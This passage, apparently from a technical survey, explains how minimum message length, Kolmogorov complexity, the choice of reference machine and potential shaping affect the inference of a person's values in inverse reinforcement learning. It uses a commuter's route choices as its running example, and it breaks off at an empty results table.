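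A common rule of thumb is to count only the part of each unknown number's code length that grows with the data, ½ log₂ n bits. For 20 mornings that is about 2.2 bits. Four times as many mornings would add one bit, because they would determine the rate twice as precisely. Adding 2.2 bits to each total gives 44.1, 18.4 and 25.2 bits, which leaves the odds at 114 to 1.

The odds change if the sender may state a different error rate with each reward function. Under the Wallace–Freeman formula, the best rate is (number of exceptions + ½) / (n + 1), which gives 7.1% for the weather rule and 2.4% for the day-by-day record. The totals become 18.9 and 24.5 bits. The record's total falls more than the rule's because the record has no exceptions, so the odds against it drop to about 49 to 1. The total for "prefers short" falls to about 26 bits with a stated error rate of 55%, which amounts to treating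 the commuter's choices as coin flips.

Without the Fisher term, the estimate would depend on an arbitrary choice of scale. With a uniform prior again, the posterior density for the weather rule's error rate peaks at 5%. If the learner instead describes the same commuter by β times the difference in reward, and converts the prior correctly, the peak corresponds to an error rate of 9.1%. The Wallace–Freeman estimate is 7.1% on either scale. Makalic and Schmidt (2026), in *Asymptotic theory and first-order bias of the Wallace–Freeman estimator*, attribute this invariance to the Fisher term. They also prove that, for a fixed number of unknowns and under standard conditions, the estimate approaches the true value as data accumulate, and its systematic difference from the maximum-likelihood estimate shrinks in proportion to 1/n. The method therefore matters most when records are short, as they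 usually are when someone is trying to learn one person's values.

### Strict MML

The Wallace–Freeman formula approximates an exact method called strict MML, in which the sender and receiver write a complete codebook before they see any data. The codebook sorts all possible data sets into groups and assigns one parameter value to each group. The best codebook gives the shortest expected message over all possible data sets.

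Makalic and Schmidt give the best codebooks for up to 30 yes-or-no trials with a uniform prior, so one can look up the case of 20 mornings. It contains just five error rates:

| Exceptions in 20 mornings | Stated error rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1–6 | 17.5% |
| 7–14 | 52.5% |
| 15–19 | 85% |
| 20 | 100% |

With this codebook, a message stating the number of exceptions takes 4.6 bits on average. It would take 8.3 bits with a codebook whose only rate is 50%, and 6.4 with one that has a separate rate for each of the 21 possible counts. The weather rule's single exception falls in the second group, so the strict MML estimate of its error rate would be 17.5%. This estimate is coarse, but 20 choices leave the true rate very uncertain.

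Finding the best codebook is difficult in general. There are about 475 trillion ways to sort 21 counts into groups. For counts on a line, one can restrict the search to groups of neighbouring values, which makes the task a shortest-path problem. *The Complexity of Strict Minimum Message Length Inference* (Farr and Wallace, 2002) gives an algorithm that solves it in polynomial time. With three routes to choose from instead of two, the known exact algorithm takes exponential time. According to *Strict MML (SMML)*, a short online guide, the problem is NP-hard in most cases, so a polynomial-time method for it would also yield one for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody has found such a method.

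The approximation is good enough for most purposes. In the yes-or-no case, Makalic and Schmidt find that its expected message length is within 0.1 bits of the strict optimum with five or more trials. It's less trustworthy near the edges of the range. For example, an interval 23 points wide and centred on 10% extends below zero, which is impossible for an error rate.

Sources also disagree about whether strict MML is consistent, meaning that its estimates converge on the true values as the data grow. The online guide says that it is, but *MML is not consistent for Neyman-Scott* (2016) shows that this fails for a well-known problem in which many groups have different unknown averages but share one unknown spread. Each new group adds another unknown average as well as more data, and neither strict MML nor its usual approximations recover the spread. A learner who watches thousands of commuters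 for a few days each, and assumes that they have different rewards but the same β, faces a similar problem. The result doesn't prove that MML would misjudge β there, but we can no longer rule that out by appealing to a general guarantee of consistency.

### Rissanen's minimum description length

Jorma Rissanen published the minimum description length principle (MDL) in 1978, ten years after Wallace and Boulton's paper. It too prefers the model that compresses the data best, and for a list of hypotheses with agreed code lengths its two-part form is the same calculation. Later versions of MDL dropped the two-part message. A popular one, the normalised maximum likelihood code, has the length

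−log₂ P(D | best θ for D) + log₂ [sum over all possible data sets D′ of P(D′ | best θ for D′)]

The bracketed sum is large if the family of models can fit many different data sets well, and its logarithm is called the parametric complexity. For an unknown error rate over 20 mornings, the parametric complexity is about 2.7 bits, almost the same as the 2.8 bits (2.1 for the statement and 0.7 for rounding) given by the Wallace–Freeman formula.

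MML and this form of MDL differ more in their aims than in the numbers they produce. MML minimises the expected length under a prior, while this form of MDL minimises the worst-case excess over an ideal code and needs no prior. MDL was originally a way to select a family of models, such as "the weather matters", whereas MML selects one fully specified model from the family. In *Rejoinder*, their 1999 reply to Rissanen and other commentators, Wallace and Dowe call this a difference in objective, not a contradiction, but they firmly reject Rissanen's view that MDL works on a wider range of problems.

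A designer who doesn't want to build assumptions about human values into a learner can't reliably avoid them by dropping the prior. The parametric complexity is infinite for many families of models, and the usual fix is a "luckiness function", a user-supplied weighting of parameter values that does much the same job as a prior. Reward learning also needs a prior because a criterion based on fit alone cannot rank the weather rule against its rain-loving variant. MML at least requires the designer to write that prior down.

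### The message as a computer program

Dowe (2010) describes algorithmic information theory as a third way to think about MML, alongside probability and concise coding. Wallace and Dowe (1999) worked out the connection formally in *Minimum Message Length and Kolmogorov Complexity*. They replace the receiver with a Turing machine that takes the message as input and outputs the data. After reading the assertion, the machine acts as a decoder for one hypothesis and then uses the detail to reconstruct the data.

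For Kolmogorov complexity, the input can take any form. *Meaningful Information* shows that one can always write the shortest input in two parts, a description of a machine followed by a program for that machine, but the machine need not represent a hypothesis about the commuter. MML requires that it does, which may make the description longer. According to *Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023), a two-part description based on a probability model is never shorter than the Kolmogorov complexity of the data, apart from logarithmic terms.

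The extra bits are useful for value learning because every MML message begins with a reward function, which Solomonoff's prior does not require. Wallace and Dowe distinguish between prediction, for which they recommend averaging over several models, and inference, which aims for a general statement about what produces the data. A learner that has to act on its conclusions may benefit from both. If two reward functions have almost equal message lengths, it can report the shorter one and retain the other, with the odds implied by the difference in length.

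The machine also encodes prior knowledge. The weather rule is short if the machine has a built-in instruction for "rain", but much longer, and so much less probable at the outset, if the sender must first define rain in terms of humidity readings. A universal machine also encodes a prior, and Wallace and Dowe say that Kolmogorov complexity seems to require Bayesian priors as well as allow them.

*Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves that there are universal two-part codes whose shortest message is longer than that of any other two-part code by at most a constant, whatever the data. A code built for commuters lacks this guarantee. However, the guarantee helps little when there is little data. The messages in the route example are 16 to 42 bits long, so a constant of a few dozen bits would be enough to reverse their order.

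### Restricting the reference machine

A restricted reference machine accepts only programs written in a non-universal language. For the commuter, the language might consist of short decision trees. Each tree checks a few conditions about the weather or the date, and each branch ends with the preferred route. A tree has no loops, so finding the route takes no more steps than the tree has conditions. Every program therefore halts, and the learner can score them all.

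Wallace and Georgeff treat probabilistic finite automata in this way. Such an automaton has a fixed number of states and moves between them at random, producing a symbol at each move. In a machine with N states, stating where a move leads takes log₂ N bits. Larger machines therefore have longer descriptions, because they need more moves and each move takes more bits. Wallace and Georgeff applied the method to seven short strings of the letters A, B and C. Brian Gaines had earlier found the best-fitting automaton for these strings at each size from one state to seven. He had no formal way to compare sizes, but thought that four states looked about right because the fit improved more slowly after that. The four-state machine also has the shortest total message. The seven-state machine fits best, but its message is no shorter than the 66 bits needed to write out the data.

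Restricting the language lets the learner prove that it has found the best reward function in that language. In the route example with a known error rate of 10%, the weather rule has a total message length of 16.2 bits. Even a reward function that matches all 20 choices needs 3.0 bits of detail, so another reward function can have a shorter total only if its assertion takes 13 bits or less. No sentence in the language is the beginning of another, so at most 2^13 = 8,192 sentences are that short. A computer can quickly check them all and prove which is best. On a universal machine, the halting problem generally prevents such a proof. Larger languages can still be hard to search. Wallace and Georgeff shorten the search by abandoning a candidate as soon as its partial message is longer than the best complete one so far.

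In return, the learner loses the ability to infer any reward function that the language cannot express, because each of these has a prior probability of zero. If there are finitely many states, the language can avoid this by including complete tables of rewards, to some fixed precision, so that unusual values have a low prior probability instead of zero. If there are infinitely many states, the language must leave out some computable reward functions. If its programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can define a reward function that gives state n a reward one higher than program n gives it. A computer can work out this function because every program halts, but no program in the language expresses it, because it differs from program n at state n.

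That example is contrived, but a restricted language can also fail to express more ordinary values. A commuter might want to have used both routes equally often over the years. The difference between the two counts can grow without limit, so an automaton with a fixed number of states cannot keep track of it. A person might also want whatever they would choose after reflecting until they stopped changing their mind. A language in which every program has a known limit on its running time can describe only reflection that ends by a deadline. Real computers are limited, so nobody escapes such restrictions entirely. Wallace and Dowe remark that "no unrestricted Turing machine exists", and that the effect of limited resources on the theory remains largely unexplored.

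The learner can sometimes detect from the message lengths that its language lacks a concept. If the commuter avoids the scenic route on market days and the language has no term for markets, every short reward function will have many exceptions, and perhaps none will take fewer than the 20 bits of the plain data. The learner can then report that it has found no explanation. It can't detect the missing concept this way when one that the language can express happens to coincide with it. If the commuter actually cares about the view, and the language can refer to rain but not to views, the weather rule still takes 16.2 bits, and the learner has no reason to doubt it until the city builds a roof over the route.

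## How the choice of encoding changes the inferred values

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in, so two learners that use different languages can infer different values from the same record, even if they apply the same rule. In the 1960s Solomonoff and Kolmogorov each proved a theorem that limits how much the length of the shortest description can differ between two universal machines. This limit is reassuring for long records, but it helps much less with a record of 20 mornings. When two reward functions lead to the same behaviour, even a longer record does not reduce the effect of the language on the choice between them.

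### The invariance theorem

Let U and V be universal machines, and write K_U and K_V for complexity measured on each. The theorem says that there is a number c, which doesn't depend on x, such that for every string x

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

Müller (2010), in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, gives a short proof:

1. Because U is universal, some string i makes it imitate V. For every program p, feeding U the string i followed by p gives the same output as feeding p to V. The string i is an interpreter for V, written in the language of U.
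2. Take the shortest program for x on V, which has K_V(x) bits.
3. Put i in front of it. The result is a program for x on U, and its length is the length of i plus K_V(x). The shortest program for x on U can't be longer than that, so c can be the length of i.

Swapping the machines gives a bound in the other direction, where c′ is the length of an interpreter for U on V. Moving from one machine to the other can therefore lengthen the description of one reward function by up to c bits and shorten that of another by up to c′ bits. Under an Occam prior, this can change the odds between them by a factor of up to 2^(c + c′).

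Estimates of the constant vary widely. *All Kolmogorov complexity functions are optimal, but are some more optimal?* (Bauwens, Kozachinskiy and Shen, 2025) collects several. Kolmogorov thought that reasonable machines would differ by hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, a small difference next to the complexity of *War and Peace*. Levin hoped for several tens of bits, and pointed out that larger constants cause trouble in formulas where the complexity is an exponent, such as 2^(−K). John Tromp later designed a very concise language whose universal program takes 425 bits. Bauwens and colleagues also give a rough programmer's estimate of 10,000 to 100,000 bits, based on the fact that an interpreter for a language like Pascal used to fit into several kilobytes.

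The theorem also allows much larger constants. Müller takes a string s of a million random bits and builds a machine that prints s if its input is 0. If the input begins with 1, the machine passes the rest to an ordinary universal machine. The new machine is still universal, and every other string becomes at most one bit more complex, but the probability of s rises from about 2^(−1,000,000) to at least a half. The same construction works for any finite table of rewards, so a universal machine could give "this commuter loves rain" a one-bit description.

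### Twenty mornings and two hundred

The result for the commuter can change even without a contrived machine. Suppose the language has no word for "dry", so the sender has to describe the condition using rain-gauge readings, which takes 8 more bits. The day-by-day record doesn't mention the weather, so its length stays the same.

| Language and record | Weather rule (bits) | Day-by-day record (bits) | Plain data (bits) |
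|---|---|---|---|
| With a word for "dry", 20 days | 16.2 | 23.0 | 20 |
| Without it, 20 days | 24.2 | 23.0 | 20 |
| Without it, 200 days | 80.1 | 230.4 | 200 |

After 20 days, the missing word changes the odds from 114 to 1 in favor of the weather rule to a little over 2 to 1 in favor of the record. A learner who accepts these odds concludes that the commuter wants whatever they happened to choose. Wallace and Georgeff's requirement that an explanation be shorter than the plain data partly protects against this conclusion. Neither message is shorter than the data, so a learner who follows them would report that it has found no explanation.

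The last row multiplies everything by ten, giving 80 rainy mornings, 120 dry ones and 10 exceptions. Each extra morning adds a one-bit entry to the record, while the exceptions add an average of 0.16 bits per morning to the weather rule. The weather rule therefore gains about 0.84 bits a day and makes up the 8 bits in less than two weeks. By day 200 it is 150 bits ahead. Another change of language would have to shift the comparison by more than 150 bits to reverse that result, so the learner can report this margin as a simple measure of how robust its conclusion is.

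At the same rate, if the language put the weather rule at a disadvantage of 300 bits, in line with Kolmogorov's guess for the constant, the rule would need about another year of daily trips to catch up. A disadvantage of 10,000 bits would take more than 32 years to overcome. These are bad cases, because a change of machine usually makes both hypotheses longer, and only the difference in length counts. Still, someone who wants to learn a person's values from a few weeks of behaviour can't use the invariance theorem to justify a careless choice of language.

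In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the word "grue" for things that are green and already observed, or blue and not yet observed. Neth uses it to show that the "natural" hypothesis need not be the short one. In the commuter example, a day could be called "drainy" if it is dry and among the first 20, or rainy and later. "Prefers scenic when drainy" matches 19 of the 20 choices, like the weather rule, but predicts the opposite route from day 21. Defining "drainy" requires a date in a language that contains "dry", but so does defining "dry" in a language that contains "drainy" and its opposite instead. The learner can't determine from the first 20 days which language to use.

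### Equivalent rewards with different lengths

Day 21 would quickly settle the question of "drainy". Potential shaping creates a problem that is harder to resolve, because adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to a reward function can change the length of its description without changing optimal behaviour.

Suppose the commuter can leave the train station by two exits. The north exit leads into a park and the south exit onto a main road, and both routes end at the office. On one account, the commuter values only walking through the park, which is worth 10 units. Let γ = 0.9, and let Φ be 10 in the park and 0 everywhere else.

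| Step | Reward, "likes the park" | Shaping term | New reward, "likes the north exit" |
|---|---|---|---|
| North exit into the park | 0 | 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 | 9 |
| Through the park to the office | 10 | 0.9 × 0 − 10 = −10 | 0 |
| South exit onto the road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Along the road to the office | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Under both accounts, the north exit has a value of 9 from the platform and the south exit has a value of 0, so the noisy choice model gives the same probabilities whatever β is. But one account describes a commuter who loves the park, and the other describes a commuter who enjoys going through a particular door and is indifferent to the trees.

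Whether the learner infers that the person's goal is the north exit or the park depends on the language used to encode the goals. If a railway company designed the language, "north exit" may well have a short code and "park" a long one. With a difference of 12 bits, the learner would favour the exit by 4,096 to 1, and watching more mornings would not change that ratio.

An Occam prior at least eliminates most of the alternatives. There are infinitely many potentials, and nearly all need a separate number for every state. For 100 states and 10 bits per number, a shaping term can add 1,000 bits. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, searched for simple equivalents directly. They took a 100-square grid with a reward of 1 in a corner and 0 elsewhere, and disguised the reward with several potentials, one of them random. Their program then adjusted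 another potential to make the total as simple as possible, and recovered something close to the original each time.

Jenner and Gleave had to define "simple". They tried a penalty on the size of the rewards, which favours functions that are zero almost everywhere, and a penalty on changes from one step to the next, which favours smooth trends. Each penalty works like a language in which certain patterns have short descriptions, although neither is a description length. They don't claim that one penalty is right. They suggest finding the equivalent reward function with the lowest penalty under each definition and showing people all of them. This seems sensible for a value learner too, at least when someone can look at the results.

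### When the choice among equivalents matters

The difference between the two accounts matters once the station is rebuilt so that the south exit leads into the park and the north exit leads to the main road. A commuter who likes the park will then go south, but a system that has learned "9 units for taking the north exit" will send the commuter north.

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the general form of this failure. If action a in state s always leads to state T(s, a), one can write a shaped reward without mentioning the next state:

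R₂(s, a) = R₁(s, a) + γΦ(T(s, a)) − Φ(s)

This formula depends on the old environment's transition function T, so the added terms no longer cancel once T changes. The advantage function is an extreme case. It scores each action by how far that action falls short of the best one in the old environment. It is a valid shaped reward, but it does little more than reward a learner for copying the original policy.

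The failure depends on how rewards are expressed in the language. Jenner and Gleave point out that a shaped reward on (s, a, s′) ranks policies in the same order as the unshaped reward, however the environment's dynamics change, because the potential then depends on the state the person actually reaches. If the reward is "9 units for going from the station into the park", the commuter still goes the right way after the rebuilding.

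However, a language that can refer to the next state also allows undetectable shifts of reward among the possible next states. If two next states are equally likely, rewards of 10 and −10 have the same average as rewards of 0 and 0, but if the probabilities change to 90% and 10%, the averages become 8 and 0. Skalse and colleagues prove that, wherever the transition probabilities change, for any average reward we choose in the new environment, some reward function produces it and agrees with all the old behaviour. A simplicity prior would give most of these functions very little weight, but how little again depends on the language.

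Fu and colleagues' remedy is to restrict the language to rewards that depend only on the current state. Such a language can express "likes the park" but not "likes the north exit". They prove that if the true reward has this form, and the environment meets a technical condition, a state-only reward that explains the behaviour leads to the right policy under any dynamics. In their simulations, state-only rewards still produced optimal or nearly optimal behaviour after large changes to the environment, while methods without the restriction failed. But the guarantee assumes that the person's reward depends only on the state, and some people enjoy an action for its own sake. If this commuter really likes going through the north door, inference with state-only rewards will wrongly attribute that pleasure to the park.

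More varied evidence is a better solution where it is available. Watching the commuter for a morning or two after the exits have changed places would settle the question. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) confirms that this variation is necessary, because even in a very general class of problems, behaviour under fixed dynamics can't rule out potential shaping. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose the dynamics. Its algorithm tries each available environment in turn until it has a rough estimate of the reward, then requests demonstrations wherever it expects to learn most. It reached the same quality of transfer as the alternatives with up to five times fewer demonstrations. The method still depends on a choice of language, since it assumes that the reward is a weighted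 sum of features that someone has listed in advance.

Questions can also separate the two accounts if they ask about single steps. Asking the commuter to compare whole journeys from the platform to the office doesn't help, because both accounts give the northern journey a total of 9. Asking the commuter to compare a walk through the park with nothing at all does help, because "likes the park" predicts a clear preference, while "likes the north exit" predicts that either answer is equally likely. Skalse and colleagues show that noisy comparisons of such fragments determine the reward of every possible step, provided that the noise has exactly the assumed form, the learner knows β, and the learner has unlimited answers.

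### The search for a natural machine

This would be less worrying if one machine were the right one. Müller tried to identify the natural machines by how hard they are to imitate. The machine with the million-bit string built in can imitate an ordinary machine using one bit, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it. Unnatural machines might therefore be the ones that other machines rarely imitate by chance.

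Müller feeds random bits to a universal machine. After each bit, the machine treats the rest of its input as some other machine would, so the bits define a random walk from machine to machine. If the walk spent a fixed share of its time at each machine in the long run, those shares would be natural weights for averaging complexity over all machines.

The random walk between machines has no long-run distribution. Müller constructs an endless chain of universal machines M₁, M₂, M₃, …, in which machine Mᵢ reads i random bits. If they are all zeros, it turns into an ordinary universal machine. Otherwise it turns into Mᵢ₊₁. The chance of following the chain forever is (1 − 1/2) × (1 − 1/4) × (1 − 1/8) × …, or about 29%. The walk can therefore leave any machine and never return, and its long-run share of time at any particular machine is zero.

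Shares do exist for some restricted families of machines, but Müller shows that there is no natural way to choose the family either. If a program relabels all the outputs of a family that works, so that each string stands for a different object, the relabelled family works just as well. For reward functions, relabelling could mean listing the states in another order, or swapping the tables for "likes the park" and "likes the north exit". Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constant must fail because of this freedom to rename things. This conclusion is not a theorem about all possible attempts, but nobody seems to have found a way round the argument.

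Bauwens and colleagues ask, more modestly, whether some complexity functions are better than others. Kolmogorov required a machine to be *optimal*, which means that no other machine gives complexities that are lower by more than a constant. Solomonoff had a stricter requirement, that the machine be *universal*, which means that it can imitate any other after reading a fixed prefix, as in the proof above. Some optimal machines can't do this, for example one that accepts only programs of even length. One might hope that the stricter requirement would remove some of the odder complexity functions.

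Requiring an optimal machine to be universal as well doesn't rule out any complexity function. For any optimal machine, Bauwens and colleagues construct a universal one that gives every string exactly the same complexity. A program that starts with enough zeros is never the shortest one for its output, so they can store a whole universal machine in the programs that start that way without changing any complexity. They prove the same for the version of complexity in which programs mark their own end.

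Bauwens and colleagues also show how easy it is to tailor a machine. Reserving a 10-bit prefix for each of a hundred chosen operations gives all of them short codes but adds 10 bits to the code for everything else. A designer could do this for "dry", "park" and any other concept that people care about. Bauwens and colleagues mention large language models as another possible source of such a measure, because these models assign probabilities to text and reflect a great deal of human experience. This has some appeal for a value learner, since human concepts would have short descriptions. But people would have to agree on a model and its training data, so they would still face the choice of language.

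Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, consider accepting a machine only if it and a reference machine can each imitate the other with a short interpreter. This excludes Müller's million-bit example. But they say it only moves the problem to the choice of the reference machine, and their own results give another reason to doubt the approach.

### Bad priors for agents that act

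A learner that only watches will eventually correct many mistakes in its prior, but an agent that acts on its beliefs may never see the evidence that would correct them. Leike and Hutter demonstrate this problem for AIXI, the idealised agent that uses a universal prior over environments, with rewards restricted to between 0 and 1.

The *indifference prior* makes all behaviour look equally good. Suppose the agent cares only about the next m steps and has two possible actions at each. The machine that defines this prior reads the first m bits of its program and uses them to decide which of the agent's actions to reverse before passing them to an ordinary machine. Under the prior those bits are coin flips, so the ordinary machine receives a random sequence of actions whatever the agent does, and every policy has the same expected reward. This machine is fairly easy to recognise as unnatural,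 because it has no program of m bits or fewer, and it no longer makes all policies equally good if the agent starts to care about a longer period.

The *dogmatic prior* is more worrying. It can make the agent follow almost any computable policy π:

1. Take an ordinary universal prior, and define a special environment that behaves exactly as this prior predicts for as long as the agent follows π. The first time the agent does anything else, all rewards become 0 for ever. Leike and Hutter call this hell.
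2. Choose a small number ε, and mix the two so that hell has 1/ε times the weight of the ordinary prior. With ε = 0.01, hell has about 99% of the total. The mixture still gives every environment a positive weight, so it is also a universal prior.
3. While the agent follows π, both parts of the mixture make the same predictions. Nothing it sees can change their relative weights.
4. Disobeying π gains nothing if hell is real, and at most 1 otherwise, so its expected value is at most 0.01 × 1 / 1.01, or just under 0.01. The agent therefore continues with π whenever it expects more than 0.01 from doing so.

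Suppose the agent earns a point for each bit it predicts correctly, and π gets every third bit right. Random guessing would get half of them right, but the agent sticks to π even as its forecasts of its own rewards become increasingly accurate. The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of encoding can affect prediction, but Leike and Hutter's result means that no such theorem can exist for AIXI's actions.

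This machine would also pass the test of short interpreters. With ε = 0.01, it can imitate the ordinary machine using only 7 extra bits. For the ordinary machine to imitate this one, the interpreter has to contain little more than descriptions of an ordinary universal machine, ε and π, and π could be as simple as "do nothing".

Leike and Hutter note that the problem affects Bayesian agents generally, so it could also arise in value learning. Suppose an assistant books the commuter's route on dry mornings. Under the weather rule, a short route is worth 0.3 to the commuter and a scenic one 0.8. A rival hypothesis gives the short route the same value, but under it a single scenic booking would offend the commuter so badly that nothing the assistant did afterwards would have any value. If the rival's description is one bit shorter, the odds are 2 to 1 in its favor. A scenic booking then has an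 expected value of 0.8 / 3, or about 0.27, which is less than the short route's 0.3. The assistant therefore books the short route every day, and because both hypotheses predict the same reaction to it, the odds stay at 2 to 1.

Some agents avoid this problem. The threat of hell doesn't affect an agent that cares only about the next reward, and a Bayesian agent that looks further and further ahead learns to act well in certain environments where every mistake is reversible. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp adds deliberate exploration, and its average performance approaches the optimum for any choice of machine. The exploration can lose a lot of reward, though, because the agent has to try actions that it believes are probably disastrous. A value learner can lose much less by asking the commuter, or by watching what the commuter books without help.

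### Neth's dilemma

Defenders of the Solomonoff prior usually answer the objection that it depends on the choice of language by arguing that the choice matters less as data accumulate. By the invariance theorem, the probability that one machine's prior gives a record is always at least some fixed fraction of the probability that another machine's prior gives it. So if one prior gives an event a positive probability, the other does too. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that, as data accumulate, the largest difference between the probabilities two such priors assign to any event shrinks to zero, except on a set of data sequences to which both priors assign probability zero.

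Defenders of the simplicity prior respond to the complaint that it is uncomputable by saying that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that this response is incompatible with their appeal to convergence, because the approximations lose the convergence that the ideal priors have.

The argument relies on Putnam's diagonal construction, the formal version of the commuter who always does the opposite of what the learner predicts. Let p be any computable prior over sequences of 0s and 1s, and build a sequence D as follows:

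- The first digit of D is 0.
- For each later digit, compute the probability that p gives to a 1 after the digits so far. If it is below ½, the next digit is 1. Otherwise the next digit is 0.

D is computable because p is. p gives each digit after the first a probability of at most ½, given the digits before it. The first n digits therefore have a probability of at most 2^(−(n−1)), and the whole sequence has probability zero. Every computable prior rules out at least one computable sequence in this way, and different priors can rule out different ones.

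Neth's simplest example is a prior that treats all digits as fair coin flips. It gives a 1 a probability of exactly ½, so the rule always chooses 0, and D is 000000… A second learner puts half its weight on coin flips and half on "always 0". If 0 stands for the short route and the commuter takes it every day, the second learner is 99.9% sure after ten days that this will go on for ever. A learner that uses only the coin-flip prior still gives that a probability of zero, and always will, so the same evidence leaves the two at opposite extremes. Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart proved in 2018 that whenever one prior gives positive probability to something that another rules out, it also gives positive probability to the two becoming polarised in this way.

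Solomonoff's ideal prior gives convergence, but no physical system can use it. Supporters of his method who use an approximation instead must defend their choice of machine, since its effects may last forever. They must also defend their method of approximation, because two methods applied to the same machine can disagree forever too.

Neth doubts that anything physical can have an uncomputable prior. This counts against treating the ideal prior as what the learner really believes and the approximation as just a tool for reporting it. Requiring all acceptable approximations to rule out the same things would restore convergence. But, as Neth says, that means ruling out some computable patterns before seeing any data, and Solomonoff's prior was supposed to make such assumptions unnecessary.

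### A learner content with a restricted class

A learner that uses minimum message length with a restricted language is not meant to find every computable pattern, so the dilemma is a much weaker objection to it.

Suppose two designers agree on a list of reward functions and on the noisy choice model, including β, but use different codes for the items on the list. Each code gives every item a positive weight. A learner's probability for any event is then a weighted average over the list, which is zero only if every item gives the event probability zero. Both learners therefore give probability zero to the same events, so the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins applies. Whichever listed reward function describes the commuter, the two learners' predictions will almost certainly converge. Unlike learners that use the ideal priors, these can run on a real computer if the list is short enough.

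This depends on the list containing a reward function that predicts the commuter correctly. Putnam's contrarian commuter won't be on the list, but it is more serious if the list leaves out something an ordinary commuter cares about. If one designer's list covers the weather and the other's covers only days of the week, both learners may settle on the best rule they have and keep disagreeing about rainy Tuesdays, however long they watch. Under noisy choice every finite record has a positive probability, so neither learner will see an outcome it had ruled out, and both will attribute too many choices to carelessness.

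Even with a shared list that includes the truth, the learners come to agree only about what they can observe. At the station with two exits, both will soon predict the north exit with the same confidence. But if "park" is short in one code and "north exit" is short in the other, one learner will still believe that the commuter likes the park and the other that the commuter likes the north exit itself. Each will keep its original odds between these two explanations until someone rearranges the exits or asks the commuter.

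## Reward functions as automata, formulas and programs

To use a restricted language, researchers have to choose one and find a way to search it. They have inferred goals expressed as logical formulas, finite automata and ordinary computer code. A few of their systems have an explicit preference for simple goals. In the others, the preference comes from a size limit, a hand-written list of candidates, or what a language model tends to write.

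### Rules that behaviour satisfies or breaks

A logical specification is a rule that a whole sequence of events either satisfies or breaks. In *Learning Task Specifications from Demonstrations*, Vazquez-Chanlatte, Jha and colleagues (2017) use the example of a robot on a grid of coloured tiles that must reach a yellow recharging tile without touching red lava. If it steps in blue water, it must also visit a brown drying tile before it recharges. A reward that depends only on the current tile can't express the drying condition, because a robot on a yellow tile may be wet or dry.

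They prefer rules to numerical rewards partly because numbers allow unintended trade-offs. They gave a standard inverse reinforcement learning method demonstrations of the simpler task, without the water, and the method found a reward that made an agent avoid the lava and recharge. But when they removed one recharging tile, the same reward made the agent go through the lava.

Their own learner needs a model of the environment, n demonstrations and a finite list of candidate rules. For each rule it uses two numbers: p, the share of demonstrations that satisfy the rule, and q, the probability that random actions would satisfy it. Rules with p below q get zero probability. The rest get a probability roughly proportional to

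2^(n × D), where D = p log₂(p / q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p) / (1 − q))

If every demonstration satisfies the rule, D is log₂(1/q). Suppose ten demonstrations all satisfy both "reach yellow", which random moves satisfy one time in 4, and "reach yellow without touching red", which they satisfy one time in 16. The first rule scores 20 bits and the second 40, so the stricter rule is about a million times as probable.

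The prior over the list is uniform, so description length does not affect the ranking. The score favours the strictest rule that fits, which is "follow one of these ten paths", the robot's version of "prefers whatever was chosen that day". That rule wins whenever it is on the list, so the person who writes the list has to leave it out, whereas a simplicity prior would penalise it for its length.

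*Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) adapts a different likelihood to the problem and gives an algorithm whose running time grows polynomially rather than exponentially with episode length. *Demonstration Informed Specification Search* (2021) handles lists that are infinite or too long to search. It breaks the problem into a series of easier ones, such as finding a small automaton that agrees with a set of example sequences, and replaces the hand-written list with a preference for small automata.

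A yes-or-no rule cannot represent degrees of preference. It can represent that the commuter avoids the scenic route in the rain, but not that the commuter minds getting wet more than being bored.

### Reward machines

A reward machine is a finite automaton that outputs rewards. It is always at one of a fixed set of nodes, which serve as its memory. Each event moves it along an arrow to another node or back to the same one, and the number on that arrow is the reward for the event.

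Suppose the commuter enjoys the scenic route only if they took the short one the day before. Two nodes are enough, one for "short yesterday" and one for "scenic yesterday". The arrow for taking the scenic route from the first node has reward 1, and the other three arrows have reward 0.

If the learner can see the rewards, it can look for the smallest machine that reproduces them. *Learning Reward Machines* (2021) describes a task with cookies where this is unhelpful. A trivial machine that gives a reward of 1 for eating a cookie and 0 otherwise predicts every reward correctly, but it stores no information that would help an agent get the next cookie. In inverse reinforcement learning, the learner can't see the rewards and has only the actions to learn from.

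In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) infer the machine from actions with Bayes' rule and the noisy choice model. They supply the environment, labels for its states, the demonstrations, the number of nodes and the list of possible reward values. They started with a uniform prior over machines, but found it useful to favour arrows that stay at the same node and give zero reward. Each arrow stays with probability 3/5 and gives zero reward with probability 3/4, and in each case the alternatives share the remaining probability equally.

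The −log₂ of a machine's prior probability is its description length in bits. With two nodes and possible rewards of 0 and 1, an arrow that leads back to the same node and gives a reward of 0 takes 1.15 bits, while one that leads to the other node and gives a reward of 1 takes 3.32. The commuter's machine takes 7.4 bits in total, compared with 8 under a uniform prior. A machine whose four arrows all lead to the other node and give a reward of 1 would take 13.3 bits.

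Topper and colleagues searched by simulated annealing, which starts with a random machine and repeatedly alters some of its arrows. It always accepts an improvement and sometimes accepts a change for the worse, so that it doesn't get stuck. They set β to 50, which made the likelihoods so extreme that the prior no longer mattered, so they raised the likelihood ratio to the power 1/T and left the prior ratio alone. In terms of message length, this divides the detail by T before adding the assertion. In the recharging task T ended at 200, so the 25,000 observed decisions counted as about 125. This adjustment restores the prior's influence, but the resulting odds no longer follow Bayes' rule, and they depend on T, which someone has to tune.

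| Task | Nodes | Demonstrations | Expert's average reward | Agent's average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
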